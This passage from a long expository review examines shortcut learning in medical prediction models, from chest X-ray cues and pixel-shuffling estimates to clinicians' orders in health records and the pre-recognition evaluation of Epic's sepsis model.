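The effusion models also show that decoding age from a model is not enough to test for a shortcut. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance differed by 1.6% per decade after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data. Training on the biased data also produced a slightly higher AUROC than training on the original data (0.901 compared with 0.882).

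Shortcut testing detects a shortcut but doesn't measure its size. It also requires a label for the trait being tested and enough patients in each group to measure the gap between groups reliably. Brown and colleagues applied it only to age and race, but a developer could in principle use it to test whether a model relies on the scanner or a chest drain.

### Estimating performance at a new hospital

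Even without images from another hospital, developers may be able to estimate how much of a model's score comes from acquisition cues. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, did this by randomly shuffling the pixels within each image. Shuffling destroys every anatomical shape and keeps only the number of pixels at each brightness. If a model trained on shuffled images can still predict the diagnosis, it must be using differences in brightness, which often depend on the scanner and its settings. The team subtracts this part of the score:

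estimated external AUROC = internal AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

The 0.5 is there because a shuffled model that has learned nothing would score 0.5, and the estimate should then equal the internal score. The table compares some of the estimates with the AUROC measured on outside data. The small arithmetic discrepancies come from rounding.

| Training data | Internal | Shuffled | Estimated | Measured outside |
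|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| COVID-19 Radiography Database | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans of the lungs | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Discharge summaries (words and letters shuffled) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The internal scores were 0.20 too high on average, while the estimates were 0.04 too low. The second average is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel, but the estimates were still off by only about 0.05 on average when direction is ignored. The estimate was closer than the internal score in eight of 11 pairings of training and outside data. It did worse for CheXpert, where the internal score was only slightly too high.

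Batchuluun's attempt to reduce shortcut learning used the database in the COVID-19 row for both training and testing. A model given only shuffled pixels from this database scored 0.80, so brightness alone reveals much of the diagnosis there. The ordinary model's score fell from 0.99 to 0.64 on X-rays from Toronto.

The method assumes that brightness patterns won't predict disease at other hospitals. When Ong Ly and colleagues tested the shuffled models on shuffled outside data, the average AUROC was 0.52, which largely supports this. For electrocardiograms it was 0.60, so the formula subtracted some signal that was still useful elsewhere, which would make the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high. For example, the position of a patient's shoulders barely changes the brightness counts, so the formula would miss a model's reliance on it. Simple subtraction also has no firm theoretical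 basis, because the contributions of real signs and shortcuts to an AUROC may not simply add up. The estimate is useful as a warning, but it can't replace a test at another hospital.

### Changing the training data or its weights

The simplest repair is to balance the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the diagnosis. In Brown's effusion data, balancing the ages left the AUROC unchanged at 0.88 and removed the detectable shortcut. For pneumothorax, developers would need drains to be equally common in patients with and without the condition. They can discard some X-rays from the larger groups or repeat X-rays from the smaller ones. Repetition has limits, since a hospital with only 20 X-rays of untreated pneumothorax would train the model on the same 20 images repeatedly.

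Reweighting has a similar effect without changing the number of images. If 750 of 1,000 pneumothorax patients have drains and 250 do not, counting each error on the patients without drains three times gives both groups equal influence.

Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, instead adjusts training to the group with the worst results. Instead of the average loss over all patients, it minimizes the largest of the group averages:

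worst-group loss = max over groups g of [(1/n_g) × Σ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

The sum covers the n_g patients in group g. For chest drains there would be four groups, since patients with and without pneumothorax would each be split by whether they have a drain. A model that misses most cases of pneumothorax without a drain would have a high loss in that group, so training would concentrate on those patients until another group had the highest loss.

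*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) describes earlier work in which group DRO failed because the groups did not match the shortcut. For instance, a model trained with patients grouped by sex could still rely on drains, just as an audit by sex can miss that reliance.

Even with suitable groups, group DRO may improve a model only modestly. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), it generally improved results more than retraining only a network's last layer, but usually less than two other correction methods. On one artificial dataset, the original model misclassified nearly all of the minority group, and group DRO corrected only about half of those errors.

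### Removing the cue from the representation

Adversarial removal uses the negative settings from Brown's test as a repair. One output learns to predict the disease and another learns to predict the cue, while the layers they share learn to help the disease output and hinder the cue output:

loss for the shared layers = disease loss − λ × cue loss

The number λ sets how strongly training removes the cue. In Brown's biased effusion data, removing the cue roughly halved the performance gap and slightly lowered overall performance. Removal can also discard useful information, because information that helps identify a drain may also help identify a pneumothorax.

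*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared adversarial removal with methods that split the embedding into one part for the disease and one for the cue, and penalize statistical dependence between them. The best models combined this split with balanced training data and did better than models that used balancing alone. The cue in the chest X-ray experiment was the patient's sex, so the result may not hold for cues such as treatments or scanners.

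Kina and Petersen tested ways to stop a model from using chest drains as a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax. In their deliberately skewed data, the AUROC was 0.23 for the comparison in which drains suggested the wrong diagnosis. Adversarial removal raised it to 0.68. Their own method, which adjusts the scores separately for patients with and without drains, raised it to 0.73 without retraining the network. Suppose 75% of the training patients with drains had a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. If the image contained no other information, a well-calibrated model would estimate the probability of pneumothorax as 75% with a drain and 25% without, and the adjustment would change both estimates to 50%.

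This suggests that the network had learned real signs of pneumothorax but gave them too little weight in its final prediction. The adjustment also lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.73 for the comparison in which drains pointed to the right answer, which is expected if the earlier score depended on them. With such a small test set, the difference between 0.68 and 0.73 is weak evidence that one method is better. A hospital can use the adjustment only if it knows whether each new patient has a drain.

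### Corrections that fail at another hospital

A repair that works on data from the training hospital may not work elsewhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and several repairs, then tested them on five other collections. On the Boston data, the rate at which ordinary models missed an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Group DRO and adversarial removal could close this gap with little change in AUROC.

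Models with a high AUROC in Boston also tended to have a high AUROC elsewhere, but models with small gaps between groups in Boston did not consistently have small gaps elsewhere. For detecting effusion, with patients grouped by age, the correlation between the gaps in Boston and the gaps elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax, with patients grouped by both sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that looked fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative in five of the 16 combinations of task and trait, and weak in three more.

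The reason is that a move to another hospital can affect groups differently. For two groups, the change can be written as:

external gap = internal gap + (change in group 1 − change in group 2)

One model, trained at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no disease, had almost the same error rate for men and women there. In Boston, the rate at which it wrongly called sick patients healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. A correction that equalizes error rates at one hospital doesn't guarantee that they will stay equal when the scanners, the patients or the frequency of disease in each group change.

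Developers with data from only one hospital can still improve their chances of choosing a model with small fairness gaps at other hospitals. Across 42 external comparisons, choosing the model whose embeddings revealed least about the trait led to smaller gaps on average than choosing the model with the smallest internal gap. Adversarial removal did best among the repairs. Yang's team compared models trained on the same data, and stronger encoding tended to go with larger gaps. Brown found that encoding is a poor guide to fairness, but the clearest evidence came from models trained on different datasets, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict. Yang's team did not test drains or scanners, so it is uncertain whether the same rule would help with those.

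Among models that identify X-rays with no disease, those with smaller gaps in error rates between groups tended to have larger gaps in calibration. That may be a worse problem than unequal error rates for a hospital that uses the estimated risk itself to decide how urgently to treat a patient.

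## What test orders, timing and notes reveal in health records

A health record contains traces of the staff who filled it in, much as an X-ray contains traces of the machine that took it. Most of these traces are ordinary entries with a name and a time, such as a blood test ordered at 4 a.m. or a pulse that a nurse checked more often than the ward's schedule required.

Informative presence means that the existence of an entry predicts something about the patient, apart from what the entry contains. The timing of a test and the number of repeats can be informative in the same way. For an outcome Y and a test result r, one can write

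P(Y | result r, tested at 4 a.m.) ≠ P(Y | result r, tested at 4 p.m.)

Two patients with the same white cell count can have different chances of dying, and the hour of the test can help predict which patient is at higher risk.

### Orders, hours and repeat tests

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) measured this effect for 272 common laboratory tests. The researchers used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006, and checked who was alive three years after that period ended.

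They first looked at test orders and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and race, simply having had a test was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). For 211 of these, tested patients were more likely to die, and blood gas tests had some of the strongest associations. For the other 22, tested patients were more likely to survive. Cholesterol tests were in this group because the two hospitals typically ordered them at routine checkups. With so many patients, even a small difference is statistically significant, so we can infer little from the 86% about the size of the effect. For the white cell count, the odds of death were 1.45 times as high among tested patients as among comparable patients without the test.

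Agniel and colleagues then compared the timing and the result of each test as predictors. One set of models used the value and any "high" or "low" flag, and another used the hour, the day of the week and the time since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, timing or results predicted better than age, sex and race. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of these tests (68%), and results were better for the other 56, including both kinds of troponin test.

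The 68% comes from models that used pairs of consecutive tests, and much of timing's advantage seems to come from the interval between them. The interval was the best single predictor for 76 of 210 tests, while the value was best for 56 and the hour for 47. When the models used only one test, and so had no interval, the value was best for 106 of 248 tests and the hour for 104.

The effect can be strong for white cell counts. In each row of this table, the normal results come from tests done at an unusual time and the abnormal ones from tests at a more ordinary time.

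| Timing of the normal result | Timing of the abnormal result | Three-year survival, normal | Survival, abnormally low | Survival, abnormally high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | 4 p.m. | 85.4% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| Sunday | Wednesday | 87.8% | 87.4% | 88.8% |
| Less than a day after the last test | At least a year after the last test | 78.9% | 97.4% | 95.3% |

The hour of a blood test predicts survival, but delaying a test until the afternoon would not be a sensible way to improve a patient's chances. The link exists partly because early-morning tests are much more likely than afternoon tests to come from inpatients, but some of it remained when inpatients were separated from other patients. Biology may also contribute, since the levels of some substances in the blood vary over the day.

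Each model was deliberately limited to one kind of test plus age, sex and race, so the study doesn't show that timing would still predict better than results in a model with hundreds of results, diagnoses and drugs.

Agniel and colleagues argue that these effects "should not be viewed as data quality problems or noise." A normal result from 4 a.m. reflects a doctor's experience and her examination of the patient, which usually appear nowhere else in coded data. In a billing database that lacks test results, researchers could guess which results were abnormal from how soon staff repeated the test. This is a good argument for using timing to describe how ill patients are, but a weaker one for using it in a tool meant to warn the doctor who ordered the 4 a.m. test, since she already knows why she ordered it.

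### Missing values, nursing entries and notes

The absence of a test order can also be informative, but developers often fill in a missing result with the average value, which treats an untested patient like a tested patient with an average result. *Mind the Missing* (2025) describes a model that instead learns a separate placeholder for laboratory tests that staff never performed. After training, the model's representation of the placeholder was clearly distinct from its representations of measured values, so it did not treat "never measured" as another measured result. This doesn't show how much the distinction affected its predictions. A missing test is also an unreliable sign of health, as the Edinburgh patients with unsuspected high troponin levels showed.

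Nurses leave a similar signal when they check a patient more often. Agniel and colleagues cite a study in which acute care patients were more likely to have a cardiac arrest if nurses recorded their vital signs more frequently. The readings might all be normal. A model given only the average pulse would miss the extra checks, but one given each reading separately can count them, even if its developers think of vital signs as purely physiological data.

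Free-text notes are harder to sort because they can contain both a doctor's suspicions and evidence about the patient's body. *Behind the paper*, a short account by Beaulieu-Jones's team of their 2021 study, groups notes with diagnoses and prescriptions as expressions of a doctor's expertise, in contrast to scans and continuous monitoring. Suppose a doctor writes that a patient "looks worse than his numbers" and that she will order a scan if he doesn't improve by noon. The record contains no order or abnormal value, but a language model could infer her suspicion from the sentence. The same note may also report what she heard through her stethoscope, so deleting notes would remove both kinds of information.

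### First-day bills from 973 hospitals

Agniel's team looked at one kind of test at a time, whereas Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues measured how well a model could predict from the whole pattern of care on the first day. They used 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018, leaving out patients who stayed only one day. For each admission they had the itemized charges from the first calendar day, which list the tests, drugs, procedures and type of room, but they had no test results, vital signs or notes.

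They trained a neural network on these charges together with demographics and admission details, such as whether the admission was an emergency. They compared it with published models that Rajkomar and colleagues had trained on full records, including notes and results. The outcomes were death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of at least a week.

| Outcome | AUROC with first-day charges | AUROC with full records |
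|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The charge model had an average of about 120 pieces of information per admission, compared with about 217,000 per patient in the full records. In predicting death, it achieved 87% of the full-record model's improvement over guessing (0.39 of 0.45), but it ranked more than twice as many pairs in the wrong order (11% compared with 5%).

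The two sets of models were built on different patients. The full-record models used data from 216,221 patients at two hospitals. The charge model had far more admissions to learn from, but it had to work across hundreds of hospitals with different practices. It was also at a disadvantage because the database gave only the date of each charge, with no reliable order of events within the day. For a patient admitted at 11:30 p.m., it had only half an hour of care to use, while the full-record models had 24 hours. These figures don't show how large the gap would be for the same patients over the same hours.

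The study shows that a model can predict these outcomes fairly well without any measurements of the patient's body. The model also had age and admission details, however, so its performance isn't due to clinicians' actions alone. Models that used only those details captured most of the predictive signal in the full-record benchmarks. Some charges are also for routine care that doesn't reflect any particular suspicion on the clinician's part.

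Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also conclude that current models extrapolate from clinicians' thinking, but their comparison doesn't establish this. Actions and measurements carry much of the same information, since a doctor may give heparin because the troponin result was high. A full-record model could therefore reach 0.95 mainly from troponin and other measurements, even though the charge model reached 0.89 from heparin and other treatments. Researchers would have to remove or change inputs in the full-record model to find out which ones it relies on.

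Their practical advice holds either way. A developer who claims that a model gives doctors new information should show that it outperforms one that uses only what the doctors have already done. Comparing the two on the same patients at the same hospital would avoid most of the problems with the published benchmarks.

The team also studied heart attack patients, of whom 5.6% died in hospital, compared with 1.7% of all patients. A model trained only on heart attack admissions from 2013 to 2017 predicted the outcomes of such admissions in 2018 better than the general model did, although the general model was trained on about a hundred times as many admissions. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that the meaning of an action depends on the diagnosis. Aspirin and heart monitoring on the first day help to identify heart attack patients among all patients, but nearly all heart attack patients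 get them, so within that group a departure from the usual treatment is more informative.

That explanation is plausible, but the team didn't test whether a specialized model would do better even with purely physiological inputs. The specialized model would also be hard to use, because the team selected heart attack patients by billing group, and a hospital would need to know the diagnosis by the end of the first day to choose the right model.

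### Why local habits do not transfer

Suppose a model trained at one hospital learns to associate a 4 a.m. blood test with high risk. At a second hospital, staff start the routine morning blood draw at 4 a.m. so that the results are ready for the doctors' rounds. The model would raise its risk estimate for nearly every patient on the ward, although the timing of the test there is unrelated to how sick they are.

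In *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, a 2023 perspective without new data, Lasko, Strobl and Stead explain this with a causal diagram. A disease has causes, C, and effects on the body, E, but a model receives neither directly. It receives observations, O, which depend on C and E and also on the site. Local staff decide which tests to do and when, and local equipment and customs affect how the results enter the record. The usual model estimates

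P(Y | O),

and this quantity can change from hospital to hospital even if the disease behaves identically. In their diagram, P(Y | C, E) would stay the same everywhere, because the site affects the outcome only through the causes and effects of the disease.

Training on more hospitals may not solve this. Lasko and colleagues note that adding a new hospital's data can restore a model's performance there, but the model may still do little better than chance at a third hospital. A model can also learn to identify which hospital a record came from, as the pneumonia networks did with X-rays, and then learn a separate set of habits for each hospital.

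Lasko and colleagues doubt that developers can delete the unstable inputs, because current practice affects nearly everything in the record. They propose splitting the model in two. A "process model", trained separately at each hospital, would estimate the state of the patient's body from local entries. A "disease model", shared by all hospitals, would predict the outcome from that estimate.

Lasko and colleagues' best example is a system that uses eye scans to decide which patients to refer to a specialist. Its error rate was 5.5% on its original type of scanner and 46% on another. One part of the system mapped the layers of tissue, and a second part judged the disease from that map. Retraining only the mapping part for the new scanner reduced the error rate to 3%. This was possible because experts could label the layers of tissue in a scan. Nobody can label the true state of a patient's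 body throughout a hospital stay in the same way, and they knew of no full version of their proposal.

### Models that predict the next entry

Many newer systems learn from whole records without being given a particular outcome to predict. Developers turn each patient's history into a sequence of tokens, such as diagnoses, drugs and tests, and train a model to predict each token from the ones before it. Language models learn to predict the next word in much the same way. For a history of T tokens, z₁ to z_T, training minimizes

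loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(zₜ | z₁, …, zₜ₋₁)

Many of the tokens in a health record represent clinicians' actions, so a model can reduce its training loss by learning what doctors usually order next. Developers can then adapt the model to predict death or readmission, or use it to generate possible futures for a patient.

The Comet models, among the largest of these, learned from the records of 118 million patients in 310 health systems, according to *TWICE* (2026), which describes a similar model for intensive care. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) reports that when Comet generated a year of future events for each of 20,000 patients, diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests and procedures appeared about as often as in those patients' real records. This is evidence that Comet imitates records well. But imitating records requires imitating doctors' habits, so the result can't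 show how well Comet represents disease.

*EHR2Path* (2025) acknowledges that its models learn a combination of changes in the patient and the hospital's patterns of measurement and documentation. *Medical world models* (2026), a review, calls the future recorded in a patient's data "not purely biological" and lists access to care and coding practice among the other influences.

How much a model learns about test results also depends on how developers define the tokens. The standard training method that *One Loss to Rule Them All* (2026) uses for comparison rewards a model for predicting the next code, but not its time or numerical value. The model therefore gets full credit for predicting that a patient will have a glucose test, whatever the glucose level is. Other developers combine the test and a range for its result in one token, so the model has to predict both.

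Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared these designs in *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models*, using records from a children's hospital in Toronto. Of their 74 prediction tasks, 27 were about whether clinicians would give a transfusion or a type of drug, perform a procedure or order a scan. A model of clinicians' habits is well suited to these tasks. Another 44 were about whether an abnormal laboratory result would appear, which requires both an abnormality and somebody to order the test. Good average performance on the tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned physiology.

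Guo and colleagues gave some versions of the model separate entries for ordering a test, collecting the sample and reporting the result, and gave other versions only the result. They conclude that the benefits of the extra entries reflected local practice and transferred poorly to adults at a Boston hospital, whose database did not contain those entries.

### Accuracy without the measured values

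Researchers can estimate how much these models depend on measured values by removing the numbers from the records and keeping everything else. Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) did this in *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* with Mistral-7B, a general language model that they trained further to predict the next token in hospital records written as text. Without the numbers, the records still showed that staff had measured a patient's potassium, but not the level.

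Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series*, had run a similar test on smaller models trained directly on each outcome, without next-event training. Their most reduced version left out both the values and the times of events. Both teams used MIMIC-IV, the Boston database that Ramadan's team had used to study discharge codes, but they defined patients and outcomes differently, so the table's figures can be compared only within a row.

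| Model | Outcome | AUROC with all inputs | AUROC with reduced inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues, values removed | Death in intensive care | 0.887 | 0.851 |
| | Death in hospital | 0.932 | 0.913 |
| | Return to intensive care | 0.794 | 0.759 |
| | Readmission to hospital | 0.775 | 0.752 |
| Al Attrach and colleagues, values and times removed | Death in intensive care | 0.785 | 0.762 |
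| | Death in hospital | 0.823 | 0.802 |
| | Death within a year of discharge | 0.842 | 0.819 |
| | Readmission to hospital | 0.699 | 0.688 |

Removing the numbers never lowered the AUROC by more than 0.036, but the loss looks larger on other measures. For death in intensive care, the AUPRC of Gupta's model fell by nearly a fifth, from 0.424 to 0.346, so a hospital that used the reduced model to flag patients would probably see more false alarms.

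Gupta and colleagues also trained a much simpler model using only the number of times each code appeared in a patient's history, without values or the order of events. It predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.868, so counts of what staff had recorded, like the first-day bills, were enough for a fairly good prediction.

Removing the time between events made almost no difference in either study. This does not necessarily contradict Agniel's results, because the models still received the events in order, and a run of five blood tests with little in between suggests close monitoring even without the times. Neither experiment tested the hour of the day the way Agniel's did.

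These figures do not measure how much accuracy comes from clinicians' actions. The remaining entries included diagnoses, and a diagnosis of advanced cancer predicts death because of the cancer itself as well as the treatment that follows. Treatments can also indicate what the missing numbers were. One code in Al Attrach's data marks the end of a potassium chloride infusion, from which a model could infer that the patient's potassium had been low.

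Removing whole categories of data wouldn't settle the question either. *Large Language Models are Powerful Electronic Health Record Encoders* (2025) describes an experiment that leaves out laboratory tests, drugs, procedures and other categories one at a time. Leaving out laboratory tests removes both the results and the fact that somebody ordered them. To separate the two, researchers would need to know which orders were routine and which were prompted by a suspicion, then compare models with and without the orders prompted by suspicion on the same patients. Neither Gupta's team nor Al Attrach's made that comparison, and most databases don't record why a doctor ordered a test.

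## Sepsis prediction before clinicians suspect sepsis

Suppose doctors order a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, for 85% of patients who develop sepsis and 10% of other patients. Take a model whose only input is whether that order exists. In a random pair of one sepsis patient and one other patient, the model ranks the sepsis patient higher if only she has an order. If both or neither have one, the pair is a tie and counts as half:

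AUROC = (0.85 × 0.90) + ½ × (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) = 0.875

Before doctors have placed any orders, this model gives every patient the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. An evaluation that used complete records would give an AUROC of 0.875, even though the model cannot warn a doctor before she is concerned.

To check for this, researchers choose a recognition proxy, a recorded event such as the culture order that they take as the time by which clinicians suspected sepsis. They then test the model only on its scores from before that event. Much of this work concerns the Epic Sepsis Model (ESM), which Epic Systems supplies with its health record software. According to Epic's figures in Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals used version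 2 (2022) in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used version 1 (2018).

### Version 1 before treatment began

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model is a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs, including antibiotics. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations and measured 0.63, according to Yang and colleagues. At an alert cutoff of six, the model's sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12% (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments. Wong's team, in their 2026 study, lists that paper among several that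 found poor ranking and calibration.

The 2021 evaluation also found that a patient's score often crossed the cutoff only after staff had given antibiotics or measured lactate. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, therefore measured how well the model predicted sepsis before clinicians had begun to act. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They treated orders for blood cultures, lactate tests, antibiotics and intravenous fluids as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. For each hospitalization they took the model's highest score up to a chosen time, because a real alert goes off the first time a score reaches the cutoff.

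| Scores counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Before the criteria and before the first of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The whole-stay figure includes scores from after patients already had sepsis, so it is a poor measure of prediction. Stopping when patients met the criteria removes those scores, but in 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed at least one of the four orders by then. Without the scores that followed the first order, the AUROC was no better than guessing. The PPV of 5% was about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so an early alert gave doctors almost no information.

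The size of the drop depended on the proxy used for recognition. The AUROC was 0.61 before the first order for fluids, 0.55 before the first treatment (antibiotics or fluids), 0.53 before the first blood culture, and 0.49 before the first diagnostic order (a culture or a lactate test). Lactate was the first sign of recognition in 47.1% of the sepsis cases, and 38% of lactate orders came from order sets, which let a doctor request several standard items at once. Some of those orders may reflect hospital protocol more than concern about the patient. If so, using lactate orders as a proxy dates recognition too early and makes the test too strict. Even with treatment as the proxy, version 1 ranked patients only slightly better than chance.

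### Other reasons for the drop

A model has less data early in a stay. At Michigan, sepsis patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of recognition and 79 when they met the criteria. To find out how much this mattered, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 for predictions before patients met the criteria to 0.51 for predictions before the first order, a drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the ESM.

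The comparison model never used orders, so their absence can't explain its drop. Scarcer data and the difficulty of predicting further ahead probably explain much of the ESM's drop too. The extra 0.06 in the ESM's drop is consistent with a reliance on clinicians' orders but doesn't measure it, since the two models differ in other ways. Yang and colleagues note that, in general, cutting off the data at a proxy changes which patients and time spans a test covers, so the fall in AUROC doesn't equal the contribution of clinicians' judgment. Leaving out the orders was also not enough to produce a useful early warning, since the comparison model's AUROC was only 0.51.

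Taking the highest score causes another complication, because patients with more scores have more chances of a high one. Suppose a useless model draws every score at random. If each sepsis patient has m scores and each other patient has n, the highest of the m + n scores in a pair is equally likely to be any of them, so

AUROC = m / (m + n)

If a model's scores are random and independent, and each patient is represented by their highest score, the AUROC is 0.25 when sepsis patients have 10 scores each and other patients have 30. It rises to 0.75 when those numbers are reversed. Real scores change slowly from one reading to the next, so the effect is much smaller in practice.

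The windows in Kamran's study differed greatly in length. Sepsis patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission, while patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours. Counting only the scores before sepsis therefore probably lowered the model's measured performance. Counting scores over whole stays had the opposite effect, because sepsis patients stayed for a median of 268 hours. The shorter windows before sepsis could easily produce an AUROC of 0.47, so that result doesn't show that the model rated sepsis patients as healthier than others at the same point in their stays. Kamran's comparison model was evaluated over the same windows, so they don't readily explain why the ESM's performance fell more.

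*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) measured this effect with a different model and different data, from 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer windows. Cutting those windows to match the times at which sepsis patients became septic raised the AUROC calculated from highest scores by 0.08.

In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), Tuttle, Maas and colleagues argue that the same method can make a model look too good. They ran version 2 of the ESM silently on 31,951 hospitalizations and emergency visits in the Boston area. Using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for sepsis patients, and the highest score of the whole visit for everyone else, they found an AUROC of 0.86. But visits without sepsis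 lasted a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for false alarms, and the method ignored false alarms in sepsis patients more than eight hours before sepsis. When the team instead tested, at each hour, how well the score identified patients who would develop sepsis in the next eight hours, the average AUROC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

The hourly check is a harder test than the highest-score method, so the gap between 0.86 and 0.62 doesn't measure bias. In the hourly check, the model must distinguish between patients at the same point in their visits and get the timing right as well as the patient. This is closer to the judgment a nurse makes when an alert appears. The highest-score method can overstate or understate a model's performance, depending on which group has the longer windows, so a study that uses it should report the window lengths for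 each group.

### Epic's reply

In response to Kamran's study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that several organizations had studied the same model in clinical use, with different workflows. The spokesperson cited published results in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% and patients received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner, without an increase in antibiotic use.

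These results and Kamran's could both be correct. An alert that repeats what one doctor already suspects might still speed up treatment, for example by bringing in a nurse or a pharmacist. But the evidence for the 44% is weak. It comes from a before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, and Dutta's team considers its potential for bias high because it used billing codes to identify sepsis patients. If staff become more alert to sepsis and diagnose milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients falls even if nobody's treatment improves. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in antibiotic timing with the ESM.

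Some news accounts also misdescribed Kamran's numbers. Becker's and the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* both said that the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time, based on its AUROC of 0.87. That AUROC means that when a patient with sepsis was paired with one without it, the model ranked the patient with sepsis higher 87% of the time. At the hospital's cutoff, the model flagged 79% of sepsis patients. The university's account is more careful about the cause. It quotes Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, who says that her team suspects the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally."

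### Version 2 at four health systems

Version 2 combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Its inputs still include medications and procedures, along with vital signs, laboratory values and nursing assessments. Wong and colleagues evaluated it in live use on 227,091 emergency and inpatient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own records. They defined sepsis by the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require both suspected infection and organ dysfunction.

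To test the model before clinicians recognized sepsis, the researchers used the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a body fluid culture as the event time if it came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The PPVs in the table are for the original event time, with the cutoff at each site set to catch 60% of sepsis patients. Lead time runs from the model's first alert to that earliest order, or to when the patient met the criteria if no order came sooner.

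| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time before recognition | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |

The AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when the team moved the event forward, much less than in Kamran's study. Some of the difference comes from the model. Wong and colleagues also ran version 1 on the same patients, and it did worse at every site, both before patients met the sepsis criteria (AUROC 0.65 to 0.84) and before clinicians recognized sepsis.

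However, the patients also differ. Kamran studied only people admitted to the hospital, while Wong's team included emergency visits. At Emory and MetroHealth, patients without sepsis stayed for a median of about five hours, and many of them were probably easy to tell apart from someone developing sepsis. The mix of patients can greatly affect AUROC. In Dutta's data, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients who went from the emergency department to a hospital bed.

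The median lead times cover only the sepsis patients whom the model flagged, so they leave out the 40% it missed. At Oregon, the alert gave essentially no notice in at least a quarter of the flagged cases. The lead time before patients met the sepsis criteria was longer, at 7.3 hours in Michigan, 1.9 at Emory and 4.2 at MetroHealth. The paper reports 10.3 hours for Oregon, but it reports the same median and spread elsewhere for the time from arrival to sepsis, so one of the two figures is probably an error.

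Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no complete blood count by then, because Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour without a blood count. This removed 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis encounters, depending on the site. These patients would have had no reliable score before sepsis, but they are not counted as failures in the AUROC.

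False alarms also remain common. For predictions 12 hours ahead, staff would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make each one more accurate.

### Silent testing and the lactate result

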